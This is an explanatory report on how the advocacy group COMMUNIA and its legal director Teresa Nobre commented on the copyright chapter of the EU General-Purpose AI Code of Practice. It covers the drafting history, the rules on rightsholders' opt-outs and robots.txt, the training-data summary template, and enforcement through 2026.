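# Teresa Nobre and COMMUNIA on the copyright chapter of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

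## Who took part, what the law says and how the Code was drafted

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary document that AI developers can sign to show that they meet certain obligations under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, can do many different tasks, and companies build them into many products. Independent experts wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and summer 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

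The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Peukert and Castets-Renard drafted the copyright chapter (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) and built it around a single commitment. A company that signs (a "signatory") undertakes to write, update and follow a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The chapter details the policy in five measures, which cover the policy document, access to web content, rightsholders' refusals to let AI developers use their work, infringing output, and complaints.

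COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, responded to all three drafts of the copyright chapter and published a commentary on every version, including the final one. Teresa Nobre, its Legal Director, was its named contact.

### Nobre and COMMUNIA

Nobre is an attorney. According to COMMUNIA's profile *Teresa Nobre*, she represents the association at the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents, trademarks and copyright, and she coordinated its work on how EU countries implemented the 2019 Copyright Directive. An older biography, Education International's *Teresa Nobre*, describes her as practising in Lisbon and lists research projects she led on copyright exceptions in education. Copyright exceptions let people use protected works without permission, and the argument over AI training in Europe is largely about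 one of them.

COMMUNIA is based in Brussels. Its members include academics, activists and civil society organisations, among them Wikimedia Europe, the Open Knowledge Foundation and the Internet Archive. In its 2024 response to the Commission, *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act*, it said its mission was to "foster, strengthen and enrich the Public Domain". COMMUNIA uses the term more broadly than most people do, to include both works that copyright never covered or no longer covers and the freedoms that open licences and copyright exceptions create. It therefore sets out to defend exceptions that allow automated copying. But it also wanted AI companies to honour more kinds of refusal from rightsholders than the drafters first proposed.

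The record only partly shows how much of this was Nobre's own work. The consultation response of September 2024 and the survey response of November 2024 both name her as COMMUNIA's representative, and when COMMUNIA (2025) announced its commentary on the final Code on social media, it credited the post to her. However, the AI Office instructed each organisation's contact to collect the views of its representatives and send one survey response, so the positions are best read as COMMUNIA's.

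### The law behind the chapter

Copying a protected work requires the rightsholder's consent unless an exception applies. Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, Directive (EU) 2019/790, contains an exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital content. Anyone, including commercial developers, may copy works for TDM if the works are "lawfully accessible" and the rightsholder has not reserved the right to mine them. Article 4(3) governs that reservation, which most people call an opt-out. Rightsholders usually opt out content on the open web through machine-readable signals.

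If a photographer posts pictures on a public website, a company may copy them for text and data mining without asking. Once the photographer adds a valid machine-readable opt-out, the company needs permission for any new copying.

The Court of Justice of the European Union is now considering, in *Like Company v Google Ireland*, whether training a large language model counts as mining in this sense. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, concluded that the questions about training were hypothetical in that case and therefore inadmissible, but analysed them anyway. He found that training involves copying protected works, and then examined whether the TDM exception covers those copies. The Code's drafters had no such guidance and assumed that Article 4 was the relevant rule.

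The AI Act left Article 4 unchanged and added duties for model providers, the companies and other bodies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Article 53(1)(c) requires each provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Article 53(1)(d) requires a public and sufficiently detailed summary of the content used in training. The template for this summary comes from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that organised the drafting of the Code and supervises these models. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) points out that the template is compulsory, unlike the voluntary Code. The AI Office prepared the two separately.

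These duties apply in addition to ordinary copyright law, under which rightsholders can sue a company in a national court for unlawfully copying their work. Article 53 instead requires providers to have an adequate policy and carry it out, and the AI Office enforces this requirement.

Article 56 of the AI Act, the legal basis for the Code, provides for codes of practice that contribute to the Act's "proper application". It requires the AI Office and the AI Board (a body of member state representatives) to assess whether a code is adequate, and it set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the first one. COMMUNIA relied heavily on the words "proper application". Its paper *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* argued that a mandate to help apply the AI Act does not extend to interpreting the Copyright Directive, whose open terms only the Court of Justice can define. Peukert and Castets-Renard accepted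 the general principle in the final text, where a recital leaves the interpretation of copyright law to the courts. Disagreement over whether particular measures followed that principle continued through all three drafts.

### From consultation to final text

The process began on 30 July 2024, when the AI Office called for participants and opened a public consultation. The consultation received more than 430 responses. COMMUNIA sent its response on 16 September, two days before the extended deadline.

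In that response, written before any draft existed, COMMUNIA said developers should recognise several kinds of opt-out signal, including those attached to websites and to individual works. It also said that companies filtering a model's output to prevent infringement should protect users' freedom of expression. In an accompanying post, it argued that existing tools can identify content but cannot take account of context, so they fail to recognise legitimate quotation and parody. The response cited a report in which Nobre had written about the same problem under Article 17 of the Copyright Directive, which deals with copyright on content-sharing platforms. COMMUNIA also asked for disclosure about training data detailed enough to be useful to creators, researchers and the public, and argued that trade secrecy should not prevent disclosure of the basic facts.

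Drafting started with an online plenary on 30 September 2024. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes four working groups, each led by independent experts the AI Office had selected as chairs and vice-chairs. Working Group 1 handled transparency and copyright. Its co-chairs were Nuria Oliver of the ELLIS Alicante Foundation and the copyright scholar Alexander Peukert, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The published copyright chapter lists Peukert as co-chair and Céline Castets-Renard as vice-chair.

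Everyone in the plenary could speak at working group meetings or comment in writing, but model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The first was held on 23 October 2024, before any draft was public. The Commission explained that providers had these workshops because the Code is addressed mainly to them. The chairs did not announce plans for extra workshops with civil society organisations and downstream companies (those that build products on other firms' models) until the third round.

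The first draft came out on 14 November 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the working groups met the following week and participants had until 28 November to comment. Participants submitted written comments through an online survey. For each measure, they chose one of four ratings, ranging from "should be removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be", and could then explain the rating, suggest changes and propose an indicator of compliance, in up to 2,000 characters each. In its response to this first survey, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), COMMUNIA wrote about copyright and wrote nothing under the measures on technical documentation.

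The AI Office promised to keep survey responses confidential, but COMMUNIA published its own, so readers can follow its arguments measure by measure. Its blog posts also report what the chairs, rightsholders and AI companies said at the meetings. Those reports come from one participant with a stake in the outcome.

The second draft appeared on 19 December 2024, after the chairs had received 354 written submissions on the first (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). Comments on it were due by 15 January 2025. Working Group 1 now held separate meetings on transparency and copyright, and the Commission scheduled the copyright meeting for 17 January. COMMUNIA obtained a speaking slot in this round and devoted both the slot and its written submission to the copyright commitments. Its report of the meeting does not name the speaker.

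The third draft, due in the week of 17 February, came out on 11 March. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) presented this round of drafting as the last, with comments open until 30 March. COMMUNIA (2025) called the new text "a mixed bag".

The 2 May deadline passed without a Code. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), credited to Nobre, attributes the delay to several stakeholders "pushing back against the Code". At the last plenary session, the chair told participants that he and his colleagues were reconsidering measures that had been in the March draft. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, just over three weeks before the obligations took effect.

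### What a signature proves

On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of the AI Act, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board also found the Code adequate. Signatories can therefore use it to show the AI Office how they comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will concentrate on checking that signatories do what the Code commits them to. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means, for instance by analysing the gaps between its own measures and those in the Code, and may face more requests for information.

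Peukert and Castets-Renard wrote limits on this protection into the chapter. Adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act, and it does not amount to compliance with copyright law. Signatories remain responsible for checking that their policy satisfies each member state's version of the Copyright Directive before they copy anything in that state, and they may be liable if it does not. A company could carry out all five measures and still lose an infringement case in a national court.

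Companies that sign the Code may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text. A provider may also leave out a chapter, but it then loses the Code's benefits for the obligations that chapter covers.

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, Kroet (2025) reported on the day the Commission released the names. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must demonstrate compliance with the copyright obligations in some other way. Meta declined to sign any of the Code in 2025 and had still not signed at the end of July 2026, according to Soares's (2026) *Brussels Gains New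 AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Signing the Code is one way to show compliance with Article 53, which still binds both companies.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have longer. When the Code came out, IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025) gave August 2027 as the start of enforcement for them. The later date matters for copyright because much of the disputed copying was done to train older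 models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, read the requests as a sign that the Office expected providers either to have signed the Code or to have met the substance of its three chapters another way. Mätzler described the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

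Copyright does not look like the AI Office's first enforcement priority. Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, on the eve of enforcement, that the office would probably begin with issues such as safety and security. Its capacity is modest. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an open letter urging the Commission to use its powers early, wanted the staff to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and named cyber risks as a possible starting point.

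The complaint channels that opened alongside the new powers also do little to help authors and publishers directly. The European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a general tool for complaints about AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, a tool for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models. Under the Code, rightsholders take complaints about a signatory's crawling or opt-out practices to the signatory itself, and they can still bring infringement claims in national courts.

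## What the copyright policy covers and what providers must publish

Measure 1.1 of Peukert and Castets-Renard's final chapter requires each signatory to set out its copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date, and make people within the company responsible for carrying it out and overseeing it. The policy must cover every general-purpose AI model the company places on the EU market and incorporate the chapter's other measures. The company does not have to publish the policy.

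COMMUNIA largely accepted these requirements. The first draft required the policy to cover a model's whole life, and it made a company that modified someone else's model responsible only for the modification and any new training data. COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* called these provisions "close to where they need to be". COMMUNIA raised one doubt about the second draft. In its survey response, *WG 1* (2025), it warned that developers of open-source models might find the policy requirement unworkable because many parties can copy and redistribute such models. The second draft applied the policy until the model was definitively withdrawn from the EU market, which a developer can hardly bring about once others hold copies. Peukert and Castets-Renard dropped that wording from the third draft onwards.

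In September 2024, COMMUNIA asked for the policy to consider the legal basis for using works, such as an exception, a licence or public domain status. The final chapter does not require this and leaves companies to decide whether to record the legal basis.

### Datasets from third parties

Developers often train on data that someone else collected. They may buy a private collection or download a public one, such as a snapshot of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Whoever first copied the works may have ignored opt-outs. Each new version of the Code changed how much a signatory had to find out about that earlier copying.

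The first draft required "reasonable copyright due diligence" before a signatory made a contract with a third party for a dataset. It also encouraged signatories to ask the supplier how it had identified and respected opt-outs. COMMUNIA accepted the principle because the duty fell on the model provider and created no new obligations for suppliers. But it was concerned about open datasets, which anyone may download under a standard free licence, usually without a negotiation where a developer could ask for assurances. COMMUNIA wanted the drafters to exempt datasets under non-exclusive free licences, unless the developer negotiated an individual contract for them. Without such a contract, the developer would still have had to find and respect the opt-outs itself.

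The drafters largely met this concern. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) required a signatory acquiring a private dataset to seek assurances from the supplier about the copyright status of the contents, lawful access to them, and compliance with the limits of any copyright exception. The signatory then had to examine whether the assurances were plausible. If it lacked sufficient assurances, as the drafters expected especially with public datasets, it had to make its own assessment from the dataset's description and a random sample of the contents, but did not have to check every work. COMMUNIA welcomed the separate rules for private and public datasets, which made model providers alone responsible for assessing public ones, and said they removed its earlier concerns.

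In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Peukert and Castets-Renard proposed reducing all this to a single check. Signatories would make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that collected the data had followed robots.txt, the file that specifies what crawlers may fetch from a website. Looking at the supplier's website or sending the supplier a question could be enough. They dropped the random samples and the questions about copyright status and lawful access.

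The final version requires no check. According to COMMUNIA, the chair told the last plenary that he was thinking of dropping the due diligence duties because every category of stakeholder had criticised them. COMMUNIA reported the deletion without objecting to it.

In place of the check, Peukert and Castets-Renard added a paragraph to Measure 1.3(2). Under that paragraph, copyright law still applies to content that third parties scraped from the internet and signatories then use for training, "in particular with regard to rights reservations". A photographer whose opted-out pictures reached a developer through a public dataset therefore keeps any claim that copyright law provides, but can no longer point to a specific promise that the developer checked the dataset first. The complaint procedure covers breaches of the Code's commitments, so a complaint about such a dataset would probably have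 to rest on the general promise to implement a copyright compliance policy.

### Data that did not come from web crawling

Ten days after the third draft appeared, COMMUNIA objected more broadly in *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* that the draft's opt-out commitments covered only data obtained by "crawling the World Wide Web". The AI Act requires a copyright policy however a provider acquires the works.

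Nobre does not appear to have written this piece. Paul Keller signed an almost identical text, Open Future's *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* (2025). Where Keller refers to a policy brief that "we" published, the COMMUNIA version credits the brief to "our member Open Future". But COMMUNIA adopted the argument and repeated it in its own analysis of the draft in April.

Keller's example was Meta's documented use of BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol, to download large collections of books, many of them pirated. This is not web crawling, so the commitment to keep crawlers away from piracy sites would not have covered it. Keller conceded the example might be extreme but argued that developers have many other ways to obtain data online without crawling.

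The third draft had one measure for material that a signatory had not crawled itself, the robots.txt check, so Keller wrote that the commitments "mostly" dealt with crawled data. That check would have revealed little about a collection of pirated books, because robots.txt files only contain instructions for crawlers. The objection applies more strongly to the final chapter, because the check is gone and Measures 1.2 and 1.3 still cover only crawling. A signatory's policy must still address copyright law as a whole, but the Code gives almost no detail on what the policy should contain for data from other sources.

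### Publishing the policy and opt-out practices

COMMUNIA's main complaint about the policy document was that rightsholders could not see it. The second draft required signatories to put a summary of the policy on their websites and to publish "adequate information" about how they respected opt-outs, including the names of all their training crawlers. Other useful details, such as the piracy sites a company excluded and the opt-out signals it honoured besides robots.txt, went only into the internal policy.

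In its January 2025 submission, COMMUNIA proposed merging the two duties into one and fixing a minimum content for the public summary:

- the piracy websites that the company excludes from crawling;
- all the crawlers it deploys;
- the other opt-out signals it honours, and since when.

COMMUNIA accepted that the Code should take account of trade secrets, but argued that these details would be of little use to rightsholders unless companies published them. For example, a website owner who wants to block a training crawler through robots.txt generally needs to know the crawler's name.

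The third draft weakened these commitments and only "encouraged" signatories to publish a summary of their policy. On opt-outs, it required them to take "reasonable measures to enable affected rightsholders to obtain information", but gave publication only as an example of such a measure. COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) said that the second draft had been far from satisfactory but had at least met some of rightsholders' needs without an excessive burden on companies.

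The association acknowledged that the AI Act itself contains only one relevant duty to publish, the training-data summary in Article 53(1)(d), but argued that Article 56 allows a code to add others if they contribute to the Act's proper application. COMMUNIA had relied on the same words to argue that the Code could not interpret the Copyright Directive. The two positions are compatible, because a duty to name one's crawlers does not change the meaning of any copyright rule. One can object that the legislators required publication in point (d) but not in point (c), which deals with the policy. But the Code is voluntary, and the European AI Office took a similar view of its scope, stating on a slide in its *Template for summary of training data* (2025) that the Code could include further voluntary commitments on the summary's level of detail.

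COMMUNIA inferred from the weakened text that AI companies disagreed with its reading of Article 56. Their views on disclosing training data are better documented. According to the AI Office's summary of the 2024 consultation, providers argued that overly detailed disclosure could create security vulnerabilities or harm their competitive position, and they wanted trade secrets interpreted broadly. They opposed revealing individual works or web addresses, the precise mix of their data, and how they processed it. Rightsholders and NGOs wanted disclosure work by work. The AI Office did not list crawler names among the things providers wanted to withhold, and the trade-secret argument for hiding those names is weaker than for hiding a dataset's composition.

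Providers also had leverage over the Code that they lacked over the compulsory training-data template because, as COMMUNIA observed, the Code could only include commitments they were willing to sign.

### Did the final Code drop every disclosure commitment?

In July 2025, COMMUNIA wrote that the final version had kept the third draft's approach, "leaving behind all public disclosure commitments". It was right about one of the two provisions it cited, Measure 1.1(2), which still only encourages signatories to publish a summary of their policy. But the other, Measure 1.3(4), had changed since the third draft.

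In the third draft, signatories would enable rightsholders to obtain information about crawlers and opt-out compliance, "for example by making public such information" and offering a web feed of updates. In the final text, they commit to "appropriate measures" to the same end "by making public such information and by providing a means" to notify rightsholders automatically of changes. Publication is now part of the commitment rather than an example of how to meet it, and a web feed is given as one way to notify rightsholders. A company that answered individual enquiries but published nothing would have had a good case for compliance under the third draft, but would find it hard to show that it had kept the final commitment.

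The phrase "appropriate measures" leaves signatories some discretion, probably over how much detail they give, but the commitment covers the crawlers they use, those crawlers' robots.txt features and their other measures for respecting opt-outs. This is close to the equivalent duty in the second draft, and the promise of automatic notification is firmer than before. Of the three items on COMMUNIA's list, signatories must publish the crawlers and, on a natural reading, the other opt-out signals they honour. They do not have to say when they began honouring each signal or which piracy sites they exclude.

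### The training-data summary

The template for the training-data summary was not available during the first two rounds of comments on the Code. In November 2024, COMMUNIA said that it could not assess the first draft's transparency measures without the template. The AI Office presented an outline of the template on 17 January 2025, two days after comments on the second draft closed.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies to all providers, including those of open-source models. The Commission adopted the template on 24 July 2025, two weeks after it published the Code. The table compares the template with the outline and with COMMUNIA's requests of September 2024. "Modality" means a type of content, such as text or video.

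| Subject | COMMUNIA's request | AI Office outline, January 2025 | Adopted template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped websites | A weighted list of the top domains | The top 10% of domains for each modality | The top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped |
| Public datasets | A list of the primary collections | Names of those above 5% of the data in the category | Names of those above 3% of the public data for a modality |
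| Licensed works | Whether each licence is exclusive | Total size per modality | Whether licences exist, and for which modalities |
| Other private datasets | A list of the primary collections | Names of those above 5% of the data in the category | Names only if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |

COMMUNIA got much of the general design it wanted. The summary covers every stage of training, and the Commission justified it as serving the interests of researchers and people whose personal data companies use, as well as copyright holders. The final template also set a lower threshold for naming public datasets than the outline had. But the template became less demanding on private data. The Commission said the levels of detail differ in order to protect trade secrets, a justification COMMUNIA had rejected in its 2024 response. COMMUNIA had also wanted companies that run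 their own AI products to describe how they protect users' freedom of expression, but the template has no section for that.

The domain list attracted the most criticism. Providers had opposed naming any scraped domains, according to COMMUNIA, while rightsholders and civil society groups wanted a complete list. Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* objected to thresholds for datasets on similar grounds. COMMUNIA had asked for less in 2024, and a list of the top 10 percent of domains comes fairly close to its request, although companies need not show how much each domain contributed. The European Federation of Journalists criticised the 10 percent limit and what it saw as room for companies to invoke trade secrets. Because the template ranks domains by the amount of content scraped, a freelance journalist's or illustrator's small website could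 easily be left off the list. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

It is also unclear whether companies should count the top 10 percent separately for each modality or across all of them, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. The January outline had specified each modality, but the final wording calls for a list that is "representative" across modalities, which leaves companies more room to choose.

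The template also makes compulsory some of what COMMUNIA had sought through the Code. Every provider that crawls the web must name its crawlers and describe their behaviour, and every provider must describe the opt-out protocols it honours. Where relevant, it must also describe the protocols honoured by third parties that supplied datasets, so a small part of the deleted due diligence measure remains. But the summary is less useful for preventing copying, because a provider need not publish it until the model goes on the market, after training has ended. Under Measure 1.3(4) of the Code, by contrast, rightsholders should be alerted when a signatory changes its crawlers.

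Early summaries have varied in quality. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading them. Gahntz had also co-written the 2024 Open Future proposal for the template that COMMUNIA cited in its consultation response, so the graders are not neutral about how much companies should disclose. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026) uses the method to grade published summaries separately for transparency and usefulness. The lab graded 64 of the 80 summaries it had found. Small developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative earned the top grade for usefulness, while every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+. On a preliminary count, the lab could not find summaries for another 46 models that it believed needed one. It said finding the summaries was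 the hardest part of the work because providers follow no consistent practice for publishing them.

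## How AI developers must respect opt-outs

Measure 1.3 of the final chapter commits signatories to using crawlers that follow robots.txt and to "identify and comply with" other machine-readable opt-outs that meet certain conditions. COMMUNIA argued through all three rounds of drafting that signatories should make the same level of commitment to both kinds of signal.

### Robots.txt and its limits

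A website's operator publishes robots.txt at a fixed address, such as example.com/robots.txt. A compliant crawler reads the file before fetching other pages and looks for instructions under its own name. Two lines are enough to turn away one crawler, here an invented one called ExampleBot:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, and the slash in the second stands for the whole site. A crawler can ignore the file and fetch the pages anyway, so a company's promise to obey it matters. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published the format's rules as RFC 9309.

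In its response to the first draft, COMMUNIA gave several reasons why robots.txt works badly as a copyright opt-out. Only whoever controls a website can set its robots.txt, and that is often not the rightsholder. The file has limited use for music and film, which mostly reach the public by routes other than the open web. It also cannot deal with embedded media files, because a page's robots.txt has no effect on a recording stored on a different domain.

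The fourth objection was that site operators cannot use robots.txt to refuse AI training as such. They have to name each training crawler, often without knowing which crawlers exist or what they collect data for. They can refuse all crawlers at once, but that also excludes search engines. COMMUNIA thought disclosing crawler names would solve only part of this problem.

Some crawlers also serve more than one purpose. The first draft had a separate sub-measure to protect a site's visibility in search after an opt-out. COMMUNIA replied that the boundary between search and AI is poorly defined, and that developers should instead honour signals that let a site refuse training but allow search indexing. The final version of the chapter only encourages signatories with search engines to ensure that an opt-out does not directly harm a site's indexing, so a news site that depends on search traffic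 may still hesitate to opt out.

### A recording on someone else's website

Robots.txt is a location-based identifier, meaning that it applies to a website. If a musician's recording is on someone else's music blog, a robots.txt file on the musician's own site won't cover that copy. The musician would have to ask the blogger, and the operator of every other site with a copy, to block every training crawler.

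A unit-based identifier applies to the recording itself. COMMUNIA named two examples in September 2024, C2PA and ISCC. C2PA is a format for storing information about a file's origin in its metadata. The musician can add an opt-out to the file before releasing it, and the opt-out stays with the file when it reaches the blog. If the blog's software strips the metadata, the opt-out is lost.

The International Standard Content Code (ISCC) avoids that problem because software calculates the code from the content. A developer could calculate the code for the copy on the blog and look it up in a registry of opt-outs. This works only if someone runs the registry and the developer checks it.

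COMMUNIA considered unit-based identifiers better suited to works that circulate as independent media files. It didn't want developers to face too many different ones, because that would raise costs and legal uncertainty. It asked for a small number of standard identifiers, a common vocabulary for saying which uses an opt-out covers, and a public registry.

### From "best efforts" to "identify and comply with"

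All three drafts required signatories to follow robots.txt, but only to make "best efforts" to follow other opt-out signals. According to COMMUNIA, the chair insisted that the Code could require full compliance only with robots.txt because no other international standard for opt-outs existed.

COMMUNIA replied that this requirement has no basis in the law. The Copyright Directive requires opt-outs to be machine-readable, not to follow an international standard, and the AI Act refers back to the Copyright Directive. COMMUNIA also warned that the lower commitment would entrench robots.txt even if better standards emerged, although robots.txt was not designed for refusing text and data mining.

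The reply is convincing on the text of Article 4(3), which does not mention standards. But a company can only program its crawlers to recognise signals that someone has specified, so the drafters had a practical reason to want a defined set. COMMUNIA moved some way towards their position. In November 2024, it wanted equal treatment for "all appropriate machine-readable means". By January 2025, it was asking for equal treatment of all *standardised* means, including future ones, and suggested that the AI Office might keep an up-to-date list.

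The final text drops "best efforts", and COMMUNIA wrote that the experts had "finally answered our calls". However, the commitment covers a protocol other than robots.txt only if an international or European standardisation organisation has adopted it, or if it meets all of these conditions:

- it is state of the art, which includes being technically implementable;
- rightsholders have widely adopted it, taking different cultural sectors into account;
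- rightsholders, AI providers and other stakeholders have generally agreed on it through an inclusive process at EU level.

Peukert and Castets-Renard strengthened the duty to respect opt-outs but tightened the conditions an opt-out protocol must meet. The third draft had accepted any protocol from a "cross-industry standard-setting process", whereas the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires adoption by a standardisation organisation. That version also adds a reference to technical implementability. COMMUNIA quoted the new wording in its July 2025 commentary but did not discuss these changes.

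COMMUNIA got the equal commitment it had asked for in January. That commitment has little practical value until other protocols qualify, and AI providers can delay the EU-level route by withholding their agreement.

Measure 1.3(2) also preserves rightsholders' freedom to opt out in any other appropriate manner. A signatory that overlooks an opt-out in an unlisted form may comply with the Code and still infringe copyright, depending on what counts as a valid opt-out under the Copyright Directive.

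### The LAION ruling

The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg addressed that question in December 2025. The photographer Robert Kneschke had sued LAION, a German non-profit that compiles image datasets for AI training, for copying a photograph. According to the law firm REVERA, the lower court had ruled for LAION under the separate exception for scientific research in Article 3 of the Copyright Directive. That exception has no opt-out, and the lower court left open whether Article 4 applied. It did comment on opt-outs, however, and Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft of EU AI Act-Related General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported that a German court had interpreted "machine-readable" broadly enough that even a statement in ordinary language could count.

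LAION won again on appeal, and the higher court was stricter about opt-outs. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* explains that an opt-out must be "machine-actionable" in practice, meaning that automated systems can reliably detect and act on it. LAION had argued that software must be able to find, understand and classify a restriction without risk of misinterpretation.

The court applied this test to the technology available when the copying took place. Language models are now much better at interpreting ordinary prose, so a sentence in a website's terms of use that failed the test might pass it for more recent copying.

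The ruling slightly helps COMMUNIA's legal argument, because the test is whether software can act on the opt-out, not whether an international standard exists. But it also shows why standards are useful. As Wolters Kluwer points out, software cannot act reliably on opt-outs at scale unless the people who write them share a vocabulary.

An IETF working group is trying to write such a vocabulary for robots.txt, which would let a site refuse a type of use instead of a list of named crawlers. If the group succeeds, the vocabulary would answer COMMUNIA's fourth objection and bind signatories, who have promised to follow any later version of robots.txt that the IETF shows to be feasible for both AI providers and rightsholders. But by December 2025 the work had largely stalled. The draft defined only two terms, "Foundation Model Production" and "Search", and neither was close to consensus, according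 to the article's author, who is one of the draft's editors.

Other groups released their own systems without the IETF. In September 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, launched an extension of robots.txt with separate signals for AI training, AI input and search. In December, a group backed mainly by US online publishers and content delivery networks released Really Simple Licensing, which also lets publishers state payment terms. Signatories have promised to honour either system only if it meets the conditions in Measure 1.3.

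### The search for agreed protocols

The Commission began the EU-level process with a survey on 1 December 2025. It extended the original deadline of 9 January 2026 to 23 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols* (2026). The Commission planned to draw up a first list of protocols from the responses and an earlier study by the EU's intellectual property office, and then discuss it at two workshops. CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* says the Commission would publish the agreed list and review it at least every two years. COMMUNIA had suggested a similar list a year earlier.

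Open Future's *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), which Paul Keller submitted for the think tank, assessed five of the seven protocols in the survey.

| Protocol | Where the opt-out sits | Open Future's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| TDMRep | On the website | Refers explicitly to Article 4(3), but cannot distinguish well between uses; limited uptake, mainly among news publishers close to its development |
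| C2PA | In the file's metadata | Mature and precise, but easy to strip and poorly suited to changing web pages |
| ai.txt | On the website | Apparently no longer maintained |
| Do Not Train registry | In a central register | Apparently no longer maintained |
| TDM·AI | In a registry, linked to the work by its ISCC code | Hard to strip and suitable for many content types, but not yet in active use |

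Open Future reported no experience with the other two, JPEG Trust and Open Rights Data Exchange. It judged that none of the five would easily pass the test of wide adoption across cultural sectors. TDMRep has the clearest legal basis of the five, but its users come mostly from one industry.

The responses did not produce agreement. *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, a summary by the picture agency association CEPIC, reported "strong disagreement" among rightsholders. According to Boniface de Champris (2026) in *Copyright & AI*, the first workshop, in June 2026, also ended in disagreement, and the Commission postponed the second. De Champris, writing on a blog run by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complained that the Commission had kept such associations out of the workshops.

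De Champris considered none of the seven protocols fit for purpose. De Champris objected most to TDMRep and to CAWG, a protocol for attaching a creator's preferences to a file, because the Commission was paying them particular attention. De Champris argued that people can alter or strip file metadata, that it does not reliably show who owns a work, and that mandating weak protocols would fragment the web and raise costs. Open Future, which supports unit-based opt-outs, also accepts that stripping is a problem. But the objection applies much less to identifiers that software calculates from the content. De Champris wanted the IETF to improve existing protocols instead, although the IETF's vocabulary work had stalled the previous year.

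The process was still under way in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). The document also mentions a nearly finished study of an opt-out registry that would use digital fingerprints to recognise works, much as in the ISCC example above. The Commission presents the registry as an additional way to opt out and wants to avoid any conflict with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which bars countries from making copyright depend on registration.

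No agreed list appears to have followed. In October 2026, Creative Commons, the organisation behind the most widely used open licences, complained in *Key Issues* (2026) of "no agreed standard" for opt-outs and a lack of respect for existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposed a standard and an EU registry, both of which COMMUNIA had requested in 2024.

### What an opt-out changes

COMMUNIA also wanted the Code to define what a developer must do after receiving an opt-out. It argued that the developer should remove the work from its training datasets and stop using it to train new models. In November 2024, it added that developers should make their best efforts to remove every instance of the work, not just one copy. But COMMUNIA did not think developers should have to make an already trained model "unlearn" the work, which it regarded as technically infeasible.

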